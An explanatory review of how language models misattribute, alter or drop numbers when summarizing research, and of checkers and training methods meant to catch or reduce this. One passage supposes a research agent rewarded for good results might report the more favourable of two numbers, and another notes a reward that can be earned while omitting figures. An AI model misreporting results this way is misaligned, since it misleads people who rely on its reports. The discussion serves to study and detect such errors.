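Binding means keeping a value tied to its attributes, such as the group, condition and statistic. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, presented in February 2026, Tan and D'Souza tested how well models do this as the number of attributes grows. They gave 52 papers from five fields to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL and compared the models' answers with one expert's annotations.

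They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the correct answers that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect score is 1. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right and it named the right paper. The table averages over both models and over both kinds of prompt, those with one paper and those with all the papers in a field.

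| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with the method, any conditions and the effect size | 0.00 |

Some of the drop from 0.44 to 0.26 is to be expected, because an answer with more parts has more chances to be wrong. The models scored 0.37 for predictors alone and 0.42 for outcomes alone. If those were independent chances of success, about 16% of pairs would be right ($0.37 \times 0.42$), and the models did better than that. The drop therefore doesn't show that linking the variables was harder than finding them.

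The F1 of zero is also suspicious. Tan and D'Souza report that on the same task, with one paper per prompt, average recall fell from 0.45 for papers with few results to 0.32 for papers with more than 30. At a recall of 0.32, the models would have to give about 400 answers for every correct one for F1 to round to zero. They gave only 4,430 wrong answers across all three tasks that involved pairs, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

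The types of error are better evidence, because in some wrong answers the model had found the right variables but connected them wrongly. Of the wrong answers in the pair tasks, 15.5% had the right two variables with their roles reversed, as if blood pressure had predicted the drug. In the two tasks that also asked for a method, with one paper per prompt, 21.6% of the wrong answers had a correct pair but linked it to the wrong method, condition or effect size. This happened most often with papers that used the same variables in several analyses.

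Models performed worse on longer inputs. When Tan and D'Souza put all of a field's papers into one prompt, the average F1 over all tasks fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2.

### How binding fails inside a model

Suppose a text lists who loves which food, and the question is who loves pie. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of getting the answer:

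- by position: pie is in the fourth clause, so take the name from the fourth clause;
- by word: take the name that goes with "pie";
- by a direct pointer to the name itself.

To separate the methods a model might use to find a name, researchers copied part of its internal state from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each method would lead to a different name. In a list of 20 clauses, position determined the answer for clauses near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from clauses near the right position. The same mixture of methods appeared in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

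A model that reads a results table this way could easily take a value from a neighbouring row. But that is an extrapolation, because most of the tests used names and objects, and the researchers themselves created the conflict between the methods.

Models sometimes store the right pairing but still write the wrong one. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), models read eight pairs of nouns and actions followed by random text, then had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. When a model was wrong, a probe could still read the right action from its vectors about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Pushing the vectors towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, so the stored pairing could change the output. The models were small, and the better ones made few errors, with Qwen2.5-14B answering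 correctly 98% of the time.

To count misattribution separately from other mistakes, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses the scores $z$ that a model gives to each possible next token. For the correct value $V$ and the other values $v$ in the prompt,

$$\text{margin} = z(V) - \max_{v \neq V} z(v)$$

A negative margin means the model favours a value that belongs to something else. The paper often traces this to recency, a bias towards whatever came last in the input. In the trial sentence, recency would favour the placebo's 21.7% over the drug's 38.3%.

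Frontier models are better at binding, but large models can still struggle with it. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested models on sentences in which a single word had to carry facts about two entities. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 model regularly failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Scientific papers may create the same difficulty with numbers, for example when 5% is the median answer to three different questions.

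### When the source contradicts what the model remembers

A model may also restate a figure it learned in training instead of the one in its source. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts. They gave each model a document containing the answer, altered to different degrees. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the answer by factors from 0.1 to 10.

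One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The correct answer in the reference source was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it wasn't given a document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Wu and colleagues found that six models generally followed a document less often the further its answer was from the one they remembered. When asked about a dose, for example, GPT-4o used the document's figure if it was plausible and otherwise gave the one it remembered, which was wrong. Where the researchers could measure confidence, the models also generally followed the document less often the more confident they were in their own answer.

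The models gave the remembered answer in only 4% to 7% of cases when the document was right and their memory was wrong, but in 21% (Llama 3) to 59% (Claude Opus) of cases when the document was wrong and their memory was right. Wu and colleagues count the remembered answers in the second case as successes because they were true, but in a summary they would be unfaithful to the source. These rates probably overstate how often models would do the same in a summary, because the models were asked to answer a question with the help of a document, not to report what it stated.

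Newer models nearly always follow a document when nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" before a question about the film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, these rates fell to about 85% and 84%, and to 72% and 71% for the best-known facts. All five models in the study followed the document essentially every time when they were told to answer only from it.

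That last condition is the closest to summarizing, which suggests that memory rarely interferes there. Other evidence supports this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions they could answer correctly by themselves. When the models saw false information first, they gave the correct answer only 8% and 12% of the time, although they were free to use what they knew.

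*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found more interference. Its most extreme passages were absurd, and one blamed a dance party for the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. When GPT-5.2 had to choose answers using only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its beliefs. But contradictions made little difference when the task was just to copy out the relevant sentence. Memory may therefore interfere more with rewording than with copying.

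Prior knowledge looks like a minor cause of distortion for ordinary figures. It could matter more for surprising figures, such as a trial result that contradicts all earlier trials, and readers often need those most. This is a guess, because Jeripity Venkata tested names, and Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for everything except copying. Neither study shows how often a summary would replace a surprising percentage with a familiar one.

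### Short summaries and news style

A model that has to fit a long paper into 100 words needs to cut something, and qualifiers are easy to cut because the sentence still reads normally without them. The trial result, for example, would still be grammatical without "after 12 weeks", "at least 10 mmHg" and "given drug A".

Length can't fully explain the distortion. In the certainty study by Belem and colleagues, many rewrites sounded more certain than the original even though they were about as long. Lee and colleagues' company summaries and GPT-4o's trial abstracts also gained important details without getting longer. Models under a word limit often seem to cut the wrong things.

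There is better evidence that style is a cause, because all five of Belem's original models changed the certainty of the same findings more often when asked to write in news style. The models probably imitate the large amount of journalism in their training data, where "discovered" is more common than "found some evidence of".

Simple language seems less harmful than expected. Four of the five models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often when rewriting them for patients than when paraphrasing them. "May" is already a simple word, so simplifying a sentence gives no reason to remove it. Models are probably more likely to drop technical qualifiers such as "95% confidence interval".

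### What training might reward

Developers have often trained summarization models on human-written summaries. For a source $x$ and a reference summary made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

which is large when the model gives the next token of the reference a low probability. Suppose the reference includes a year that isn't in the article. The model can only reduce this quantity by learning to supply such details from memory or by guessing, so training rewards it for being unfaithful.

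Reference summaries contain unsupported details, such as the background that human writers added to the science summaries in Liu and colleagues' tests. That is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not that it causes many of the wrong numbers that today's models produce, since these models also go through several other kinds of training.

White's study offers only weak evidence that training on summaries could damage how models represent numbers. It compared two versions of BART trained on different sets of news summaries. With values up to 999.9, the probe identified units correctly 73% of the time for one version and 44% for the other. With values below 100, it scored about 99% for both versions and over 99% even on random vectors. The low scores therefore look more like a problem with training the probe than damage to the models.

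Chatbots also learn from preference ratings, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers. A common method gives each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

and then trains the model to write answers with high scores. If raters chose the more confident of two otherwise equal summaries 55% of the time, its score would be higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Training would then push the model towards confident wording, even though the raters barely cared. A rater who doesn't open the source has no way of knowing that a "may" has gone missing.

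It's unclear whether raters prefer confident summaries. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, most of the people who chose a wording for a medical result preferred the cautious version. But most of them had advanced degrees and knew the question was about wording, so ordinary raters comparing whole answers might choose differently.

Differences between models are the best reason to suspect that training contributes to distortion. When asked to rewrite the same findings in news style, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty more often than it raised it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did the reverse. Style alone can't explain opposite results from the same instruction, and the companies' training methods are an obvious possible cause. Testing whether preference ratings are responsible would require running the same rewriting test on one model before and after it is trained on them.

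### Which cause fits which error?

Weak binding between numbers and what they describe is the explanation that best fits misattributed numbers. Papers written by research agents are a useful test because their results were new, so the agents could not have recalled them from training. Even after allowing for chance matches, most of the unsupported numbers in these papers seem to be values from the agent's files attached to the wrong thing. Poor representation of numbers would mostly produce values that appear nowhere in those files.

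Training could also explain some of these errors. An agent that has learned to produce impressive papers might pick the better of two available numbers, which would look just like a binding error. The direction of the errors could separate the two explanations. Binding errors should make the agent's own method look worse about as often as better, while errors caused by a reward for good results should mostly make it look better.

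Style and training seem to explain lost qualifiers better than a lack of ability does. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the degree of certainty, the models did it more often, which shows they were already able to keep more hedges than they did. The effects of style and training are harder to separate, since both can make a text sound more confident.

If models distorted claims only by shortening them, they would drop "clearly" from "clearly lowers" as readily as they drop "may" from "may lower". Most of the models in Belem's study instead strengthened cautious findings more often than they weakened confident ones.

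## How can a restated number be checked automatically?

In the only direct comparison, the most reliable method checks both a number and the words around it. It accepted 7 of 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by research agents, while an LLM judge accepted 19 and a plain search for each number accepted 50. But it also failed to confirm about half of the correct numbers.

To see what each method can catch, suppose a model makes the swap described earlier and restates a median forecast of 5% as "5% of respondents expect extinction". The source neither supports nor contradicts that sentence. If "expect" means giving extinction at least a 50% chance, the share of respondents who expect it could still be 5%.

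### Searching for the number

Value matching only checks whether each number appears in the source, so it passes both the sentence about extinction and "The median answer was 5%."

Searching the source for a restated number can catch invented numbers if the source is short. The news articles that Katwe and colleagues used to test their own method contained about three numbers each, so an invented number would rarely match one by chance. The financial articles contained about 11 each. A research agent's files can contain many thousands of numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered numbers and searched all the files for the altered values, 87% matched a number somewhere in them.

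Alfaqeeh and colleagues allow for ordinary rounding, so 0.87487 supports 0.8749. They also let a percentage match a decimal, as 8.04% matches 0.0804.

### The Quantity Hallucination Index

The Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI), which Katwe and colleagues published in September 2026, is a more elaborate form of value matching. It is one of three parts of their CHI score for summaries. Software extracts amounts, percentages, dates and other quantities from the source, the model's summary and a human-written reference summary. It stores each number with the nearest noun phrase, so that a $4.2 billion acquisition price stays separate from $4.2 billion of annual revenue.

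Two numbers can then match in any of four ways:

- exactly, after the software converts them to the same format ("2.5K" and "2,500");
- approximately, if they are within 5% of each other;
- by calculation, as when a half-year total is the sum of two quarters in the source;
- as dates, so that "last Tuesday" matches the right calendar date.

The 5% margin is also a problem for p-values. It accepts 0.051 as a restatement of 0.049, although only 0.049 is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

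Software that also accepts numbers calculated from those in the source could let through many more errors. A source with 11 numbers has 55 pairs, so accepting the sum or difference of any pair would allow as many as 110 additional values, each with its own 5% margin.

The bigger weakness is that the index scores a number only as present or absent. The stored noun phrases could help catch a misattributed number, but the index uses them only to choose between possible matches. "5% of respondents expect extinction" therefore gets the same score as a correct sentence about the median.

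### What the index's formula rewards

Let $I$ be the set of numbers in the source, $R$ those in the reference summary and $G$ those in the model's summary, and let $n$ count the members of a set. The index combines five quantities.

| Symbol | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $\frac{3\,n(I \cap R \cap G)}{n(I)+n(R)+n(G)}$ | Overlap of all three texts |
| $b$ | $\frac{2\,n(R \cap G)}{n(R)+n(G)}$ | Overlap of the summary and the reference |
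| $c$ | $\frac{2\,n(I \cap G)}{n(I)+n(G)}$ | Overlap of the summary and the source |
| $d$ | Share of $G$ in neither $I$ nor $R$ | Invented numbers |
| $f$ | $\frac{n(R)-n(I \cap R)+n(I \cap R \cap G)}{n(R)+n(G)}$ | Meant to measure numbers the summary missed |

$$\text{QHI} = \frac{e^{a}+e^{b}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{c}+e^{d}+e^{f}}$$

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful summary, but $c$ appears only in the denominator, so overlap with the source lowers the score unless the reference contains the same numbers. The last quantity seems to have a sign error, because it rises when the summary keeps a number that the source and reference share.

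Take a source with ten numbers and a reference summary that uses two of them. A model's summary also contains two numbers.

| The two numbers in the model's summary | QHI |
|---|---|
| The same two as the reference | 0.51 |
| The same two, but each attached to the wrong quantity | 0.51 |
| Two others, copied correctly from the source | 0.37 |
| Two invented numbers | 0.30 |

The faithful summary in the third row scores well below the misattributed one in the second, and not far above the invented one. The index mostly measures whether a summary includes the same numbers as the reference.

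The published scores also don't fit the published formula. Since $a$ and $b$ can't exceed 1 and the other three quantities can't be negative, the highest possible score is $2e/(2e+3)$, or about 0.64. If all three texts contain exactly the same numbers, the score is only 0.50. Yet the paper gives a score of 0.95 to a summary whose one figure is correct.

Katwe and colleagues tested the index on 1,600 summaries of news articles by 16 older systems, including versions of BART and T5. Its ranking of the systems correlated at 0.39 with their average human ratings. With only 16 systems, this could easily be due to chance (the paper gives p = 0.12 for a slightly higher correlation of 0.41). The correlation with ratings of consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness, was 0.07.

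For single summaries, the correlation with consistency was 0.08. One table in the paper describes 0.39 and 0.08 as agreement with human judgments about quantities, but another describes the same figures as agreement with the general ratings. The existing ratings don't include a separate one for numbers, so it is unknown whether the index agrees with people about numbers.

### Entailment checkers

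An entailment checker compares whole statements, so it could detect that a chance has been restated as a share of people. SummaC, from 2022, uses a small model trained to recognize whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and combines the results for the sentences in a summary. In the version that Katwe and colleagues ran, a sentence loses points only if the source contradicts it. If the source says that respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, that version would pass "5% of respondents expect extinction" even with a perfect model, because the median doesn't rule that out. To reject the sentence, a checker has to require that the source support it.

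MiniCheck, from 2024, does require the document to support the statement. It consists of small models trained to approach GPT-4's accuracy at judging this. On the same 1,600 summaries, its scores for individual summaries correlated at 0.38 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.13 for SummaC. People had given 82% of these summaries the top rating, which left little variation for any checker to predict.

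MiniCheck's developers also run a public ranking of such checkers, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. A later version of MiniCheck, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, set a new record there in a round that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. These models all date from 2024, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

A good overall score doesn't show that a checker is good with numbers, because most test collections mix numerical claims with every other kind. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), for example, compares a new detector with trained checkers on three collections, only one of which records the type of each error. A checker could score well by spotting invented people and events while missing most swapped percentages.

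Entailment checkers also fail to detect omissions. In an example from Katwe and colleagues, a bank reported higher revenue but also set aside $1.5 billion for bad loans, citing the risk of a recession. MiniCheck gave a perfect score of 1.0 to a summary that included only the good news. They count the summary as unfaithful, but the source entails every sentence in it, so the problem is a misleading omission.

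### Checking the words around the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim-to-evidence checker for papers written by research agents, where the source is a folder of results. It tests whether a number in the paper belongs to the result the paper describes. The checker uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same paper and files.

The checker first collects the same kinds of number as the labelled sample, all with at least two significant digits. With each number, it collects the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then collects every value in the agent's results files, along with labels such as column headings and file names. It leaves out the agent's notes and code, because a number written there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

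The checker next looks for a matching value, skipping large blocks of raw data because a paper's summary statistics rarely come from them. If it finds no match, it labels the number "untraced".

If something does match, the checker compares the words. Let $C$ be the set of content words around the number in the paper, and $E$ the set of words that label the matching value in the files. The context score is

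$$s = \frac{n(C \cap E)}{\sqrt{n(C \cup E)}\,\sqrt{n(C)}}$$

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when either set contains many words that the other lacks. The checker keeps the best score among all the matching values and requires it to be at least 0.12.

Files full of similar results could produce a good score by chance. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The test gives

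$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{11}$$

and requires $p \le 0.1$. With no such decoys, $p$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single one raises it to 0.18, so the real number has to beat all ten. A number that passes both tests is "certified", and one that has a match but fails either test is "unattributed".

The paper works through two examples, one about a quantity from quantum physics called half-chain entropy and one about a neural network.

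| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the agent's paper | Half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits | An encoder obtains 0.1000 |
| Matching values in the files | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" | A training setting |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Checker's verdict | Certified | Unattributed |
| Human verdict | Supported | Misattributed |

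Value matching would have accepted both numbers. The checker rejected the second, but only just, because 0.11 is barely below the threshold.

### Would it catch the sentence about extinction?

The checker would skip "5% of respondents expect extinction" because 5 has only one significant digit. Suppose instead that the median had been 5.2%, and the results file labelled it with the words "survey", "extinction" and "median".

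Taken alone, the wrong sentence has three content words: "respondents", "expect" and "extinction". One of them is in the label, and the two sets contain five different words in total, so the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.26$$

The wrong sentence, "The median chance of extinction was 5.2%", shares two words with the label and scores 0.58. The correct sentence scores higher, but both are well above 0.12. If the file had no similar values nearby, the wrong sentence would also pass the decoy test, and the checker would certify it.

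A real paper would have more text around the number. With 15 content words and still only one in common, the score would fall to 0.06 and the checker would reject the sentence. The result therefore depends heavily on the surrounding text.

A stricter rule could require the sentence to name the same statistic as the file. That would catch this swap, but it would also reject a correct paraphrase such as "the middle answer was 5.2%". *VERITYGATE* (2026), a set of checks for text that a model writes from structured records, checks the link between a number and its record in a separate test called number binding.

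### How do the checks compare?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran these methods on the 211 reported results that people had labelled. The LLM judge was Claude Opus 5.5.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 158 | 50 |
| Context score alone | 95 | 8 |
| Context score and decoys | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

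Value matching rejected few errors. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues report separately, it accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Comparing the words removed most of these errors, but it also removed 63 correct numbers.

Adding the decoys helps mainly with invented numbers. The context score alone accepted 18.9% of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately altered, and the decoy test cut this to 1.3%. Apart from these altered numbers, the decoys removed only one more wrong number and 17 more right ones, so someone who worries only about misattribution could leave the decoys out.

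Claude recognized far more of the correct numbers than the checker did, but it accepted nearly three times as many wrong ones. The checker's search had also found the possible matches for Claude, so a judge that had to search the files itself might do worse.

The two methods work best together. On the 129 results not used to tune any method, the checker accepted 57 numbers, of which 51 were right. Claude accepted 52 of those 57, including all 51 that were right, so requiring both to agree removed five of the checker's six errors. When Claude accepted a number that the checker had not, it was right in 40 of 50 cases, which is too unreliable to replace a human check.

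Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker performed worse when it used a small model to score how similar two texts were in meaning, instead of comparing exact words. To match the precision of the exact-word version, it had to be so strict that it certified only 21 of the 129 numbers. In a results file, the labels for a mean and a standard deviation may differ by only a few letters, and a general similarity score can easily miss the difference.

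### Why "not verified" does not mean false

The checker is so cautious that it leaves most supported numbers uncertified. It certified 49% of the supported numbers in the labelled sample, but certified numbers were overrepresented there, and weighting to correct for this lowers the estimate to between 34% and 39%.

The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 labelled results, but 80 of those 126 were supported. Treating "not certified" as "wrong" would therefore be a mistake for nearly two-thirds of the uncertified results.

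The researchers examined 37 of the correct numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right value but the context score was slightly too low, usually because one sentence reported several numbers. In 18 cases, another entry in the files scored higher than the right one. In the other 6, the decoys matched equally well, as can happen in a large table of similar results.

This makes it risky to rank agents by their share of certified numbers. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the numbers trace back to the files, not to how easy the files are to read. As evidence, they report that the checker certified about half of the supported numbers in the labelled sample, both for Sol and for the other agents.

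That argument is weak, because the sample was chosen so that about 40% of the numbers were certified, which pushes the agents' rates closer together. Astra's files also seem easier to match, since a checker that recognized only a third of the supported numbers in Astra's papers could hardly have certified three-quarters of all the numbers in them. Clearer labels in the files probably explain some of the gap.

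A low share of certified numbers is hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 5.5, one of the agents, the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, although 99% of them appear somewhere in its files and the benchmark's own judge rated its papers highly for integrity. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims and found that some of the numbers were correct but came from sentences crowded with other figures, and some were calculations that the agent had never saved. The judge had tested only two or three points about numbers per paper, so it could have missed errors outside the main results.

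The checker also couldn't handle every paper. Of the 135, 16 had files too large for the researchers' storage, 15 exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, and 2 failed. It needs the paper to be written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the results to be in a format that software can read. It would have to be adapted to check a summary of a news story or a medical article.

LLM judges can also reject correct claims if they aren't given enough of the source. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two systems that answer research questions with citations. In the first round, the judge was given only shortened versions of the passages that one system had cited, and marked 18.9% of that system's cited claims as supported. When it was given the full passages, 57 of 132 verdicts changed and the share marked as supported rose to about 54%. A check that reports "unsupported"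 should therefore also report how much of the source it received.

### How well do models judge claims elsewhere?

Models do much worse on real citations than on tidy test claims. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a scientific paper misreports a paper it cites. The models had to decide whether the cited paper supports the citing paper's statement, contradicts it or gives too little information to judge.

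One collection, SciFact, contains short scientific claims that people simplified from citations. The other contains 222 citations as they appeared in leading journals. The scores below are the average F1 over the three answers for models that saw only the abstract of the cited paper. A perfect score is 100.

| Model (2025 versions) | SciFact claims | Real citations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 84.9 | 34.4 |
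| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 75.5 | 35.9 |

The models were especially bad at identifying real citations that misreported their source, with F1 scores of 12 to 17 on that class. The labels may be partly to blame, because the researchers put citations with minor inaccuracies in the same class as outright contradictions, so a model lost points for calling a nearly correct citation "supported". The abstract may also have lacked the relevant result. Adding sentences from the full paper helped Qwen-Plus only slightly, and a search for relevant passages raised its score to 43.3.

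Several of the errors involved quantities. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, labelled the claim that "90% of SIDS deaths" happen in babies under six months as supported, although neither figure was in the abstract. It seems to have given that label whenever a claim's topic matched the abstract's, and it did so for 87% of the test claims. After further training on this task, it labelled the SIDS claim correctly, and its overall score on SciFact rose from 35.6 to 87.4.

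Even after such training, models confused different statistics about the same subject, as in the sentence about extinction. A model accepted the claim that Nigerian doctors were the largest group of doctors in the United States who had trained in sub-Saharan Africa, although the cited abstract reported only that their number had *increased* the most.

In another case, the model may have been right. The claim was that a total of 1,000 people in the UK carry an infection without symptoms, but the cited paper gave only a rate. The annotators used their knowledge of the UK's population to mark the claim as contradicted. The model classified it as having too little information, which is correct if the claim must be checked against the source alone.

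*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested how well models sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The models got 48% to 54% right, compared with about 17% for random guessing if the categories were equally common. A model could recognize a faulty claim and still choose the wrong label, for example by marking a partly inaccurate claim as unsupported. The scores therefore can't be compared with accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

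*DeepFact* instead tests how well checkers judge whether claims in AI-written research reports agree with the scientific literature. The claims may come from any part of a report, and numerical claims are not scored separately. The paper compared several checkers on 621 claims. Four relied on short extracts from search results and judged 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims correctly. About 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have done slightly better. These four checkers often answered "unsupported" because their search had failed, and one recognized only 37% of the supported claims.

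The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for whole documents and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1, it cost about $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost around $350. Checking ten related claims together lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

People can use such a checker without trusting it completely. After the specialists reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence on the hidden test items, their accuracy rose from 60.8% to about 80%. It reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents, though seeing the items again each time may have helped. In the first review, the agent led them to correct their answers on 22.4% of the items and misled them on 2.8%.

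## What reduces the distortion?

Software that inserts the figures can guarantee that they are copied correctly, but no current method guarantees that the sentence around a figure describes it correctly. In a 2025 study, training cut the share of summaries with an unsupported statement by about a quarter, though the study gives no separate result for numbers. Choosing the best of several drafts is the oldest of these methods, but it has the weakest evidence of reducing errors with numbers.

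### Choosing among drafts

A model can write several drafts of a summary, and a checker can then pick the one whose numbers have the best support. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, did this for BBC news articles with a system called HERMAN. It worked in four steps:

1. Take an article and its one-sentence summary by a journalist, and label the quantities in the summary "verified".
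2. Make a false copy by swapping the quantities for others of the same type from the article, such as one date for another, and label those "unverified".
3. Train a small network to tell the two versions apart.
4. Score every draft from a summarization model with this network and keep the draft with the highest score.

HERMAN classified about 80% of the test summaries correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every false quantity came from the article itself, so the training targeted misattributed numbers, which can't be caught by checking whether a number appears in the article.

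The "verified" examples were a bigger problem. About 55% of the journalists' summaries contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% contained one that also appeared in the article. A network could therefore score well by labeling a quantity as verified only if it was *missing* from the article. That backwards rule would be right for all of the false copies and about 70% of the true ones, or roughly 85% overall, which is better than HERMAN did. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether HERMAN had learned it. In one of their examples, HERMAN chose a draft with "six-year-old girl" over one with the correct "three-year-old girl".

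The measured gains were small. For BART, the strongest of the three summarization models, HERMAN's choices raised the word overlap with the journalists' summaries from 44.6 to 44.8 out of 100. Always choosing the shortest draft raised it to 45.4, but those drafts contained fewer quantities (0.69 per summary, against 0.92 with HERMAN). Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7, and chance alone would often produce a split that uneven (p ≈ 0.36). In 21 trials, at least two volunteers thought both summaries were equally unfaithful, and choosing between drafts can't help when all of them are wrong.

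Newer systems have better checkers, and some choose sentences instead of whole drafts. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores each sentence for factuality and then selects sentences within a length limit. This helps because a long draft often contains at least one error, and a good checker could drop the bad sentence and keep the others. But a sentence such as "The share was 38.3%" can lose its meaning when the sentence before it is removed. The agent that Lee and colleagues built for company reports takes a similar approach, choosing between summaries by two different models.

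All of these methods cost extra generation and checking for every summary.

### Training with a reward for faithfulness

Training changes the model itself, so it adds little or no computation when the model writes a summary. But it requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

One of the more thoroughly tested methods is CANOE, which Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, developed with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They started from facts in Wikidata, a public database, such as the country where Super Mario originated. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question about each fact. The database supplied the answer, so software could check a model's answer by simple comparison. The 10,000 training questions were of four kinds:

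- the passage states the answer directly;
- the answer requires combining up to four facts;
- the relevant passage is mixed in with others, in random order;
- the passage contradicts common knowledge, for instance by placing Super Mario's origin in France.

For each question, the model makes several attempts. Each attempt contains some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. An attempt earns one point if the short answer is correct, one if the output has the right format, and one if the model can still answer the question correctly when it sees only its own long answer and not the original passage.

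The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ for the same question, in units of the standard deviation $s_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

If four attempts score 3, 3, 2 and 0 points, the average is 2 and their values of $A$ are about 0.8, 0.8, 0 and −1.6. Training then makes the two best attempts more likely and the worst one less likely, and penalizes the model for moving too far from the original.

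Si and colleagues tested summaries of BBC articles with MiniCheck, the entailment checker described earlier. The table shows the share of summaries in which MiniCheck found every statement supported.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2% | 75.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions lowered Llama's score to 62.2%, so the gain came from the rewards and not just from the data. The paper's headline claim that a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o refers to the average over 11 tasks. Most of those tasks were short questions, and several used false passages like those in training. On summaries, GPT-4o scored 80.7%, higher than any of the trained models.

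The main results don't score numbers separately. Training on questions with false passages teaches a model to follow its source instead of its memory, but memory looks like a minor cause of wrong figures. The questions with mixed passages may help more with numbers, because the model has to take the answer from the right place. When Si and colleagues replaced the mixed-passage questions with easy ones, Llama's average score on long answers fell from 74.6 to 70.2. The untrained model scored 66.6. Replacing the false-passage questions had about the same effect.

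### Can a model earn the reward by leaving numbers out?

CANOE can give full marks to a long answer that omits or misstates numbers, because the answer only needs to contain the fact that the question asks about. For example, "Super Mario originated in Japan" would earn full marks even if the model left out every number in the passage or added a wrong release date. Questions about figures would partly fix this, especially if they also asked which group and statistic each figure belonged to.

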